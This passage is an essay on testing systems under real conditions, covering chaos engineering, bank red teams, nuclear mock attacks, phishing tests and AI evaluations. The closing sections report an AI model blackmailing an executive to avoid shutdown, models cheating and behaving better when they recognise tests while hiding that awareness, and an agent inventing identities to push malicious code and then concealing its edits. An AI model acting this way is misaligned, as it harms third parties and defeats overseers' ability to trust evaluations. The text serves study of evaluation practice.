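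Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is about five minutes old, which is a long delay if viewers see a blank screen. So the platform also counts successful and failed starts every second, and it automatically ends the experiment if the harm is excessive. Afterward, it removes the fault and the extra servers and compares the two groups statistically.

If the prediction holds, the engineers can run the experiment on a larger share of users. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book by Netflix's engineers published by O'Reilly, advises building up from small experiments to those on all of a company's traffic, which inspire the most confidence and carry the most risk.

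Engineers call the systems and people that a failed test can affect its blast radius. Netflix limits it in several other ways. Experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, when the people who could fix a problem are at work. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect no more than 5 percent of the traffic in any of the company's three regions. No experiment may run while engineers are moving traffic out of a region that is having problems, because the platform's assumptions about how much traffic to expect no longer hold.

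Testing on a small share of users and stopping quickly when something goes wrong both reduce the damage. At the invented bank, a full outage costs £20,000 a minute, so noticing a problem five minutes late costs £100,000 if all customers are cut off. If the test reaches only 1 percent of them and the damage shrinks in proportion, the same delay costs £1,000.

The Netflix engineers admit in *Minimize Blast Radius* that some experiments meant for a small percentage of users set off a chain of failures that reached many more. They had to make an emergency stop, which they say prevented a much larger crisis. A limit of 1 percent is therefore partly a prediction about how the system behaves. The experiment may prove that prediction wrong, so the company needs a way to stop it that works even when failures spread past the limit.

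### What the limits hide

An automatic stop needs a threshold, and Netflix's engineers found it hard to set one for errors. A single faulty device that keeps retrying can produce enough errors to make a harmless experiment look dangerous. They had to raise the threshold substantially, so a real problem has to grow larger before the platform ends the test.

Comparing the test group with another group can also miss a fault that affects few users. Suppose that the test group has 100,000 people, that half of them try to start a video, and that 100 of them own a brand of television on which the fault stops every video from starting. About 50 videos fail to start. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of more than 200 video starts between two groups of that size, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the fault.

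Netflix could put more owners of that television into the experiment, but Basiri and colleagues (2019) write that the company has been reluctant to do so because it would expose them to more risk. Those owners would also gain the most if engineers found the fault. An experiment that is safe and informative for viewers as a whole can therefore include too few viewers of some kinds to reveal the faults that affect them.

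Passing a test shows only that the system can handle the kind of failure the engineers tried. In one Netflix experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped well. Netflix later had an incident with the same service because none of its servers appeared in the internal directory that other programs use to find them. The testing tool could imitate only one type of error at each point, and it did not imitate missing directory entries.

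The experiments have still found faults that would be hard to spot by reading code. In one experiment, the platform delayed a service's answers by about 900 milliseconds. Requests waiting for those answers filled all the available slots, so the system rejected new requests and temporarily gave viewers a default answer. The engineers fixed this by shortening the time a request could wait.

Netflix at first left teams to design their own experiments, and few used the platform regularly. The central team then began generating experiments automatically, with software that skips any fault likely to hurt viewers, such as the failure of a service with no fallback. Skipping these faults is sensible, because testing a known weakness on a live system does harm and teaches engineers little. But it also means the automatic experiments cover fewer faults than an engineer who knows the service well could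 choose.

### Google's imaginary earthquake

Netflix's experiments mostly test software. Google's engineers also wanted to know whether the staff could cope, so they started the company's Disaster Recovery Testing in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Once a year, they spend several days breaking live systems and keep experts and managers from helping.

The first tests had to be safe and cause no disruption. They got teams to take part, though Krishnan writes that some turned out not to be very useful. Later tests went further. In one, which simulated an earthquake around Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, the testers took down a real data centre and disconnected the headquarters from the network.

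Some teams had tried to avoid the outage by moving their services from the data centre to their own workstations, but those were in Mountain View, so the services failed anyway. The outage also disrupted the systems that check passwords, which locked most teams out of their computers. The engineers couldn't work, so they all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafés.

Offices elsewhere in the world were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but the setting that would redirect the alerts depended on a system that was down. The system for approving internal requests kept working, but nobody could use it because the approvers and the people who could have named replacements were all in Mountain View.

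A copy of Google's software would not have shown this, or what happened when Google tested its emergency phone line. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 found it, but the line could hold only 40. In a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre needed a large amount of diesel and couldn't find the emergency spending procedure, so they found an employee who was willing to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

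Hundreds of people work on the exercise for several days, and it has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company revenue. A technical team reviews every test beforehand, and every test needs a plan for undoing it. During the exercise, experts in a command centre watch all the tests at once. When something unexpected happens, they reverse the test or repair the fault themselves. A team that already knows its service would fail a test can declare this in advance and skip it, but no team can skip a test by declaring that its service would pass.

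The locked workstations show that the equipment for stopping a test should not depend on anything the test might break. If the people in the command centre had relied on the same password system, they could have locked themselves out too.

### Attacking a bank without warning its defenders

Unlike computer faults, attackers choose when to strike and hide from the people looking for them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities require the most important banks, exchanges and insurers to undergo threat-led penetration tests. In each test, a red team copies the methods of the groups most likely to attack that institution and uses them on its live systems.

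The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how to run such a test. It warns that the attack could crash or damage critical systems, and that the bank could lose data or reveal it to outsiders. The rules follow the approach of the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook that treats three years as the normal interval between tests because of their cost.

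The bank first appoints a control team, a small group of senior staff who manage the test. Specialists then study the bank and its likely enemies, usually for about four weeks, and propose scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks and reports weekly to the control team and the authority's test managers.

The people who defend the bank's computers don't know about the test. Apart from the control team, only the bank's board, the testers, the specialists and the authority normally know, and they refer to the test by a code name where possible. The Commission reasons that defenders who expected an attack would probably be more alert than usual.

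Because the test is secret, defenders who spot the testers may take them for criminals and shut down a payment system or call the police. The regulation therefore lists the defenders' reaction as a risk separate from the attack itself. When anyone at the bank detects the testers, the control team has to hear about it and, if necessary, keep the response from escalating. This only works if someone on the team has enough authority to tell the security chief to wait.

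The head of the control team may suspend the test without asking anyone if it threatens data, property or important services, including those of other institutions. This is sensible, because someone who sees a system failing at night shouldn't have to wait for an official to call back. If the test can't continue in secret, the bank may as a last resort let the attackers and defenders finish it together, but the authority has to agree first.

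This abort rule depends on judgement much more than Netflix's does. There is no control group to show how the bank would be running without the attack, and the testers may spend weeks doing nothing that customers could notice. A computer couldn't easily decide when the risk had become exceptional. A person can, but that person also wants to finish a legally required test that took months to prepare.

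Sometimes the red team gets stuck. Real criminals could spend a year trying to steal a password, but the testers have limited time and have to obey the law. The control team can then give them what the rules call a leg-up, such as a login to the internal network. Without it, the bank might learn only that its network is hard to break into, and nothing about how well it could catch an intruder already inside. The testers must list every leg-up in their report, because a successful attack that began with a supplied login doesn't show that a criminal could have got in.

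Leg-ups may also make the test safer, since testers who can ask for help have less reason to try something reckless. The testers' plan has to say which tactics they may and may not use, including how far they may go in deceiving staff. They may not deliberately interrupt an important service or attack systems outside the agreed scope.

Before the testers leave, they have to remove the hidden entrances and malicious software they installed and securely delete any passwords they collected. The regulation also calls for "kill switches" tied to the scope and date of the test. Like the practice fluid that reached real patients, a forgotten hidden entrance could do damage long after the exercise.

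The defenders learn about the test when the attack phase is over. Within ten weeks, they go through the attack again with the red team, step by step. The ECB says nobody passes or fails, which reduces the penalty for a poor result and should make it easier for defenders to admit what they missed.

Customers get less consideration. The control team has to assess the risk to third parties and to the financial system, and the testers need insurance that covers negligence. But the bank doesn't have to ask its customers whether they accept the risk, and it couldn't ask all of them without revealing the secret test.

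### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The bank's defenders can keep protecting it during the test because they treat every intruder as real. Guards at a nuclear power plant can't protect it from real attackers while they are firing blanks at pretend ones.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run mock attacks on power plants since 1991. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that each plant provides two sets of guards. One set takes part in the exercise, while the other keeps protecting the plant with loaded weapons in case real attackers take advantage of the confusion.

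According to NRC staff, inspectors prepare for a mock attack by spending a week at the plant, touring the site and discussing possible attacks with its staff. They write the scenarios, and a trained team of mock attackers rehearses them. The plant has two weeks to object to anything it finds unrealistic. During the exercise, both sides carry weapons that fire blanks and laser equipment that registers hits. The attackers try to reach a set of important equipment and pretend to destroy it.

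The NRC tells the plant when the mock attack is coming, both for safety and so that the plant can arrange the second set of guards, but this removes the element of surprise. EHS Today reports that GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, criticized earlier exercises because plants used more guards than on a normal day and because rubber guns did not simulate real gunfire.

Because plants get notice of the exercise, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that 57 plants had been tested by 1998 and that the mock attackers succeeded at 27. Owners had strengthened security before the tests, so the plants were probably more vulnerable on ordinary days. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC, puts today's failure rate at about 5 to 10 percent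 of plants a year.

NRC staff say the exercises still find weaknesses that written security plans don't show. For example, inspectors have advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets so that they don't shoot each other.

The NRC nevertheless decided in April 2026 to stop leading the mock attacks. According to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will instead observe one exercise run by each plant after the current three-year round of inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC-led drills will end by 2028. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the changes to security inspections as a whole will keep the same goals and use about half the resources.

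Lyman objects that a plant in charge of its own test has many ways to make sure its guards win. The NRC staff's description of the programme gives this objection some support. It lists three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios that the NRC designs. None of them applies when the plant runs the exercise and the NRC observes.

The commissioners have told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if security gets noticeably worse. But the exercises are one of the main ways to notice a decline. If plants choose easier attacks, their results could improve while their security gets worse.

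### A reactor and a courthouse

The worst accident during a safety exercise may be Chernobyl. *Minimize Blast Radius* recounts that on April 26, 1986, staff at the Soviet nuclear plant were testing a backup source of electricity for the pumps that cool the reactor. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, they went ahead with the test while the reactor was far below the planned power and protections were disabled, and the reactor exploded.

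Netflix's engineers don't let experiments start while traffic is moving between regions, because their safety limits assume normal conditions. A similar rule at Chernobyl would have cancelled the test as soon as the power went outside the planned range. Instead, the crew continued the test in conditions nobody had planned for, much like the instructor who lit the mattress in the New York drill.

The emergency stop made matters worse. It lowered control rods into the reactor to shut it down, but a design flaw made the rods increase the reaction in part of the core at first. The stop was most dangerous in the conditions the test had created. Engineers can't assume that a stop they have practised under normal conditions will work when the system is failing.

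The crew also couldn't have started with 1 percent of the reactor. When a test can't start small and its harm can't be undone, the only protection left is to stop it before the harm occurs.

The second failure did no damage to the system under test. On September 11, 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who had entered the county courthouse after hours. The two worked for Coalfire, a security company that the state's court administration, the Iowa Judicial Branch, had hired to test its defences.

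The two sides disagreed about what the testers were allowed to do. The testers say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that their client had authorised physical tests at five locations. SC Magazine reports that the Judicial Branch confirmed the contract but said it had not intended or expected anyone to force their way into a building. Diaz (2026) adds in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six law enforcement officials had told the men they were free to go before the trouble began. Leonard was the county sheriff.

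The testers were initially charged with burglary and possession of burglary tools. The charge had been reduced to trespass by the time the county attorney dismissed the case in January 2020, according to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). The testers sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000 (Goodin, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, 2026). They say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but it did not settle what the contract allowed.

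Limits on the damage to computers would not have protected the testers, who were the people at risk here. They could easily have suffered worse than an arrest, since deputies who find strangers in a dark courthouse may draw their guns.

The rules for European banks address both problems. The testers' plan must list permitted and forbidden tactics, and the control team and the authority must approve it before the attack. In Iowa, a line about locked doors at night might have exposed the disagreement before the test began.

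The control team also handles alarms, but a bank's managers can give orders only to their own staff. In Iowa, the state's Judicial Branch had ordered the test, and a county sheriff responded to it. Warning every deputy would have made the test less realistic. The Judicial Branch could instead have told one senior person in the sheriff's office, who would have kept quiet until the deputies called and then confirmed that the men were there to carry out a test.

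## Tests whose subjects do not know they are being tested

Many testers, like the red teams that secretly attack European banks, make the believed stakes real and try to keep the actual stakes low.

The method works only if the subjects believe the deception, the deception does little harm, and future subjects can still be deceived. Once people have learned to recognise a test, it shows only how they behave when they know they are being tested.

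### Bait money and forged licences

Police forces use the method to test trustworthiness. In an integrity test, an undercover officer might hand in a "lost" wallet at a police station, or investigators might leave cash in a car and send a patrol to search it. Investigators then compare the sum they planted with the sum logged by the officer being tested. New York City's police department has run such tests for decades.

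Planting wallets to test police officers meets the conditions well. Officers handle lost property all the time, so a planted wallet looks like any other. An honest officer loses a few minutes, and the department can afford to lose the money. Officers know that such tests exist, but this matters less if they can't tell which wallets are planted. Suppose an officer handles 99 real wallets for every planted one, and the planted one is a perfect copy. He has no reason to put the chance that a given wallet is a test above 1 percent. To be sure of passing, he would have to treat all 100 wallets honestly, which is what the force wants.

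The temptation still has to resemble one that subjects would meet on the job. If an undercover officer keeps pressing money on someone who has refused it twice, the test mainly measures resistance to persistent pressure, and a court may call it entrapment. Testing officers at random gives an estimate of how common theft is in the force, while testing those with many complaints is more likely to catch a thief but yields a failure rate that can't be applied to the rest of the force.

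US government investigators used the same method for a test that could have been disastrous if done carelessly. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how they set up shell companies, forged a licence to possess radioactive material and sent copies to two American suppliers. Both sold them a "category 3" quantity, enough to injure a person permanently. That quantity could also do billions of dollars of damage in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

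The investigators made sure they never took possession of what they ordered. They researched the shipper beforehand and paid the suppliers as any customer would. When each package arrived, an investigator checked that it was the right one and refused delivery, so it went back to the supplier. Refusing delivery did not weaken the test, because the suppliers had already made their mistake when they shipped the package.

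In 2007 and 2016, GAO had stopped once suppliers agreed to sell. Going as far as delivery showed that no later step would have prevented the sale. Buying twice also suggested that a criminal could combine small orders to get a quantity for which suppliers would have to verify the licence if it were bought in one order.

The NRC, the regulator whose controls had failed, agreed that the operation never put the public at risk. It also wrote that an attempt to order a third source had failed because the forgery was discovered.

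The investigators also wanted to test whether US customs officers would check the licence for an imported shipment, but they had to give up. Some foreign suppliers referred them to American subsidiaries, whose goods would not have crossed the border. Others wouldn't use the shipper that the investigators trusted, which made importing from them unsafe. One foreign supplier checked the forged licence with state officials, although no US rule required it, and the officials alerted the FBI.

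Some risk remained after the packages had gone back, because GAO was telling the public that forged licences worked and the regulator did not expect to close the gap before the end of 2023. The public version of the report therefore leaves out some details of the method and one finding that criminals could exploit.

### Fake phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies send imitations to their staff and count how many people fall for them. This is mainly a test of reliability, because the employees are trying to do the right thing on a busy day. It carries little risk, since the company can discard any password that someone types into the fake page.

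Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied phishing tests at a large company. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied them at UC San Diego Health. In both studies, some randomly chosen employees saw a training page when they fell for a test email, and others didn't.

| | **Lain and colleagues** | **Ho and colleagues** |
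|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months | 8 months |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | 8 |
| Clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Effect of training | 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower |

So the tests did little good as training and may have done some harm. Lain and colleagues suspect that the training page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey after the study, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people answered the survey, so this explanation is tentative. At UC San Diego Health, more than half the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

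A 1.7-point improvement also does little to protect an organisation, because one click may be enough to do the damage, as one press was on Petrov Day. If 20 employees each have a 10 percent chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 88 percent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the chance of at least one click is still 82 percent.

The tests are more useful as measurement, but the failure rate can mislead. Of the ten emails Ho and colleagues used, one about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, and one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. A manager who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report that failures had fallen by 94 percent, even if nobody had learned anything. Both studies avoided this problem by varying the order of the emails and keeping an untrained group for comparison.

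The failure rate also reflects staff working without part of their usual protection. UC San Diego Health had to set its email system to let the fake messages through. For one month, a setup error caused the system to quarantine nearly all the fake emails sent to two of the groups that received no training. Precautions can also make the result harder to interpret. The company that Lain and colleagues studied didn't check whether employees had entered their real passwords, so some of the people counted as victims may have typed nonsense to annoy a scammer.

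A secret test can still reveal things that an announced one can't. At that company, a short warning above the fake email cut the number of clicks by almost two-thirds, and a more detailed warning was not significantly better. This may overstate the effect of warnings, because the company put them only on its fake emails and some employees may have learned that a warning meant an exercise. The test also showed how quickly staff report suspicious emails. About a tenth of their reports arrived within five minutes, soon enough to help the company block an attack before most people had read the email.

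People are also easy to deceive even when they know they may be tested. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that their employer sent fake phishing emails, yet about 10 percent clicked in the first month. Hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the eighth. Genuine messages about holidays and shared documents arrive all the time, so nobody can treat every one as a trap.

### What the deception costs

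In the California study, the two most successful emails were about vacation policy and the dress code. People click on things that affect their lives, so a designer who wants a convincing test will be drawn to subjects that can hurt the people being tested.

In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent its staff an email promising a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 employees responded and later learned that they had failed a phishing test and would get no bonus. The company apologised. In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a fake alert about a case of Ebola on campus. It also apologised, admitting that the message had caused unnecessary panic and might have undermined trust in public health announcements.

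Some people who read the false Ebola alert might mistake a real outbreak warning for another test, which could harm others too. GoDaddy's email is simpler to judge. It was cruel in the middle of a pandemic, and a fake parcel notice would have tested much the same skill.

Even a milder email can cause too much confusion. Lain and colleagues report that the company had planned a ninth message imitating a scam in which criminals pose as the chief executive, but cancelled it because of the confusion it caused.

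In the formula for the loss ceiling, distress and lost time belong under *c*, the cost of running the exercise, because they occur even when the exercise goes to plan. If 20,000 employees each spend five minutes worrying about a fake email, the organisation loses nearly 1,700 hours.

School shooting drills can do more serious harm. Some American schools only lock the doors and practise keeping quiet, while others have used masked "gunmen" and simulated gunfire, sometimes without telling the children it was a drill. ElSherief, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied 54 million social media posts linked to 114 schools, from before and after their drills. Signs of anxiety, stress and depression rose by 39 to 42 percent. The study covers announced drills as well as secret ones, so it can't show how much of the increase was due to deception. Social media posts are also an imperfect measure of mental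 health.

In a 2025 report on these drills, the National Academies recommended announcing them in advance and leaving out simulated violence and deception. That seems right even if the size of the harm is uncertain. A child who believes a gunman is in the corridor is terrified, however safe the building is. The school also gains little from that fear, since children can learn to lock a door and stay quiet without it.

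### Whether to warn people

In 2024, Google's security team argued for announced drills. In *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests*, Matt Linton compares fake phishing emails with early fire drills, which organisers held without warning. Linton writes that the emails make staff resent the security team and create extra work for the people who handle reports, and that there is no evidence they prevent successful attacks. Linton suggests sending an email that is clearly labelled as a drill, explains how to spot phishing and asks the reader to practise reporting it.

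The usual reply is that a warning would change the behaviour being measured. That is why Lain and colleagues didn't tell employees about their study, and why the European Commission keeps a bank's defenders uninformed. An email labelled as a drill can show whether staff can find the button for reporting it, but not whether they would notice a scam while busy with other work.

Both sides have a point, because they have different aims. Google's proposal is better for teaching people, especially as the secret tests taught them so little. An organisation that wants to know its failure rate needs some secrecy, but it doesn't have to deceive everyone every month. If the true rate is 10 percent, a random sample of about 400 employees will usually estimate it to within three percentage points, so a company with 20,000 employees could leave the other 19,600 out of the test.

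Economists have argued about deception for decades, and most of their journals reject experiments that use it. Tim Cason, a former journal editor, joked that he might publish a paper based on deception but would then reject every later paper from the same laboratory. Gneezy thinks the strongest reason against deception is its effect on later research. He describes an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) in which researchers deceived some participants, told them so afterwards and invited them back. They were less likely to return than participants who hadn't been deceived, and many who did return behaved differently.

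In a review, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) found that people who have been deceived become more suspicious, but found little sign that the suspicion spreads to others through a laboratory's reputation. The effect on people who have been deceived matters for a company because it tests the same people again and again.

Gneezy favours weighing the harms of deception against its benefits, at least for online experiments. He points out that economists already accept outright lies in some field studies, such as those in which researchers pose as car buyers to measure discrimination. The salesperson loses time that could have gone to a real customer. The American Psychological Association's rule makes this weighing more concrete. It allows deception only if no effective honest method is feasible, and requires researchers to explain the deception to participants as soon as they can and let them withdraw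 their data.

The purchases of radioactive material pass the first part of this rule, because a supplier who knew about the test would have checked the licence, but GoDaddy's bonus fails it. The second part is awkward for anyone who plans to repeat a test, because explaining the trick makes people suspicious of the next one. Neither phishing study debriefed everyone. Employees who avoided the emails weren't told about the test, and neither were those in the untrained groups, even if they clicked.

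Neither study asked for consent to the particular test. Lain and colleagues argue that the emails exposed people to no more risk than their ordinary inboxes, where real phishing arrives regularly. This is a good defence of a fake parcel notice but not of a fake bonus, which exploits a hope that only the employer can fulfil.

An employer can ask for more general consent by telling staff that it runs secret tests, which topics it will never use and what will happen to the results, without revealing the dates. Ho and colleagues write that UC San Diego Health promised employees that their results would not affect their jobs. Letting people opt out, as LessWrong eventually did on Petrov Day, respects them more, but those who remain may be unusually cooperative. The case for compulsory tests is stronger for police officers, because the public can't opt out of police power.

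### AI models that suspect a test

An AI model may be harder to deceive than a police officer. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined what models do when their goals or survival are threatened. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 handled email for an invented company and learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed him in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that the scenario was a test.

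This is a correlation, because the model's own description of the scenario determined which group each run fell into. In some runs, the model may have reasoned more carefully, which led it both to notice that the story was contrived and to reject blackmail. It may also have decided on blackmail first and then described the scenario to fit that decision. To show that the belief caused the behaviour, researchers have to change the belief and keep everything else the same.

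Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that reducing a model's awareness of being tested led to more covert harmful behaviour, and that increasing it led to less. This is better evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, although intervening inside a model may change other things too.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a simpler experiment in which two Claude models were given a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of how agents behave cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour in obvious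 tests may be weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. It found, by contrast, that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose both changed the results a great deal, in opposite directions.

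A wrong guess about the purpose could explain why tests made these models look worse. A model that thinks it is taking a test of persistence may push past a warning it would respect in ordinary work. This may also reconcile the two studies, because peralice added a line telling the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes pre-release tests of models. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning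 to detect safety tests* (2026) reports Neo Research's finding that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and the 96 percent figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour. A separate measure comes closer to showing this. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal workings during behavioural audits, and another AI model scored the findings. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the scores indicated that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32 to 36 percent. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better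 or worse, or by how much.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to mention its suspicion, either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often but disclosed its awareness more often. Researchers who sort runs by what the model writes, as in the blackmail experiment, may therefore count many runs as "unsuspecting" when the model did suspect a test.

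More realistic details will help only up to a point. The police officer has little reason to suspect that a wallet is part of a test, because nearly all wallets are real. But a model hardly ever finds proof of an executive's affair minutes before he plans to shut the model down, except in a test. If such scenes occur in 99 tests for every real case, a model that knows this should be 99 percent sure that it is in a test, even if every email looks perfect. Publishing the tests may make this worse, because later models can learn about them from their training data.

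Misbehaviour in safety tests may therefore fall only because models recognise more of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of the cases it takes for real and in 5 percent of those it takes for tests. If it recognises a tenth of its tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 27.5 percent of them. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises nine-tenths, they will see it in 7.5 percent. The successor will look almost four times safer, although it is just as dangerous in use.

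Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations and will become harder to detect as models improve. It mostly undermines good results, because a model that behaves well may be honest or may have recognised the test. A model that misbehaves has still shown that it will do so in at least some circumstances. Suspecting a test does not fully excuse the misbehaviour, because the model can be wrong, as Mythos 5 was when it took real people for simulated ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

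Developers can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. OpenAI has started to track the difference between how models behave in tests and in real use, which works for everyday decisions but not for rare temptations such as blackmail. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. If a model did so reliably, an openly announced test would be as good as a secret one. But checking this requires some cases that the model believes are real, and the surest way to produce them is to connect the model to something real.

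## AI safety tests that reached real targets in 2026

During tests of their hacking ability between January and July 2026, several AI models attacked companies and people who had no part in the tests. In most cases, the evaluators found out long afterwards.

Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides a piece of data, the flag, on a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The model works as an agent, taking a series of steps without waiting for a person to approve each one.

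### Why evaluators remove the safeguards

AI companies release their strongest models with filters that block attempts at hacking. Because a blocked attempt shows only that the filter works, evaluators switch the filters off to find out what the model could do for a criminal who got round them. The company needs that information to decide how strong its safeguards should be.

Evaluators also want realistic surroundings. Irregular tests models for leading AI companies before release, partly to find out whether a model could run a whole hacking campaign by itself. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that a scenario without internet access can be too artificial to answer that question, because real attackers rely on the internet.

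Both choices raise the actual stakes. Removing filters lets a model do more damage to whatever it reaches, and internet access lets it reach anyone online rather than only a simulated network. The combination is much more dangerous than either choice alone, because a properly sealed network limits an unfiltered model to simulated targets, and filters will often stop a model on the open internet. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied most closely.

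The amount of testing adds to the danger. Irregular typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. Each run behind Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody can review all of this activity as it happens, so a model may attack a third party for hours before anyone looks.

### Internet access on purpose

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to compare a new simulated network with one it already used. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in all, with the developers' filters off. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

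According to OpenAI (2026), which made one of the models, the instructions listed the networks to attack and named several systems as off limits. The instructions didn't explain what the agents could and couldn't do on the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats this count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

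In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Evaluators began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

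The one-hour response was fast, but the agents had become active on July 25. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because the institute had set up nothing to monitor the evaluation itself. The institute also admits that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage, but a less careful person might have run it on an ordinary computer.

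The institute had earlier judged the risk of internet access acceptable. It now says that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The judgment may well have been right for earlier models. But if a model is too weak to do much with internet access, its weakness is one of the safety measures, and that measure is lost when a stronger model is tested, even if the evaluators change nothing else.

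The risk of a test can grow quickly as models get stronger, even if the settings stay the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator makes 1,000 runs with open internet access. With a weak model, one run in a million harms a stranger and the typical damage is £10,000, so the expected damage is £10. With a much stronger model, one run in 1,000 does harm and the typical damage is £1 million, so the expected damage is £1 million. The test is also more valuable with the stronger model, which has more dangerous abilities to discover, but its value is unlikely to have grown 100,000 times.

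Years of harmless tests with weak models make internet access look safe, but they are weak evidence of how the next model will behave. The institute had made a similar assumption about its instructions. It hadn't told the agents to leave strangers alone because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

Evaluators now have to revisit such judgments within months. On December 1, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two new OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had gone outside the limits of their tests in July, never did. A risk assessment written for Sol would have been out of date after about four months. An approval for internet access should name the models it covers and expire when a stronger one arrives.

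### Internet access by mistake

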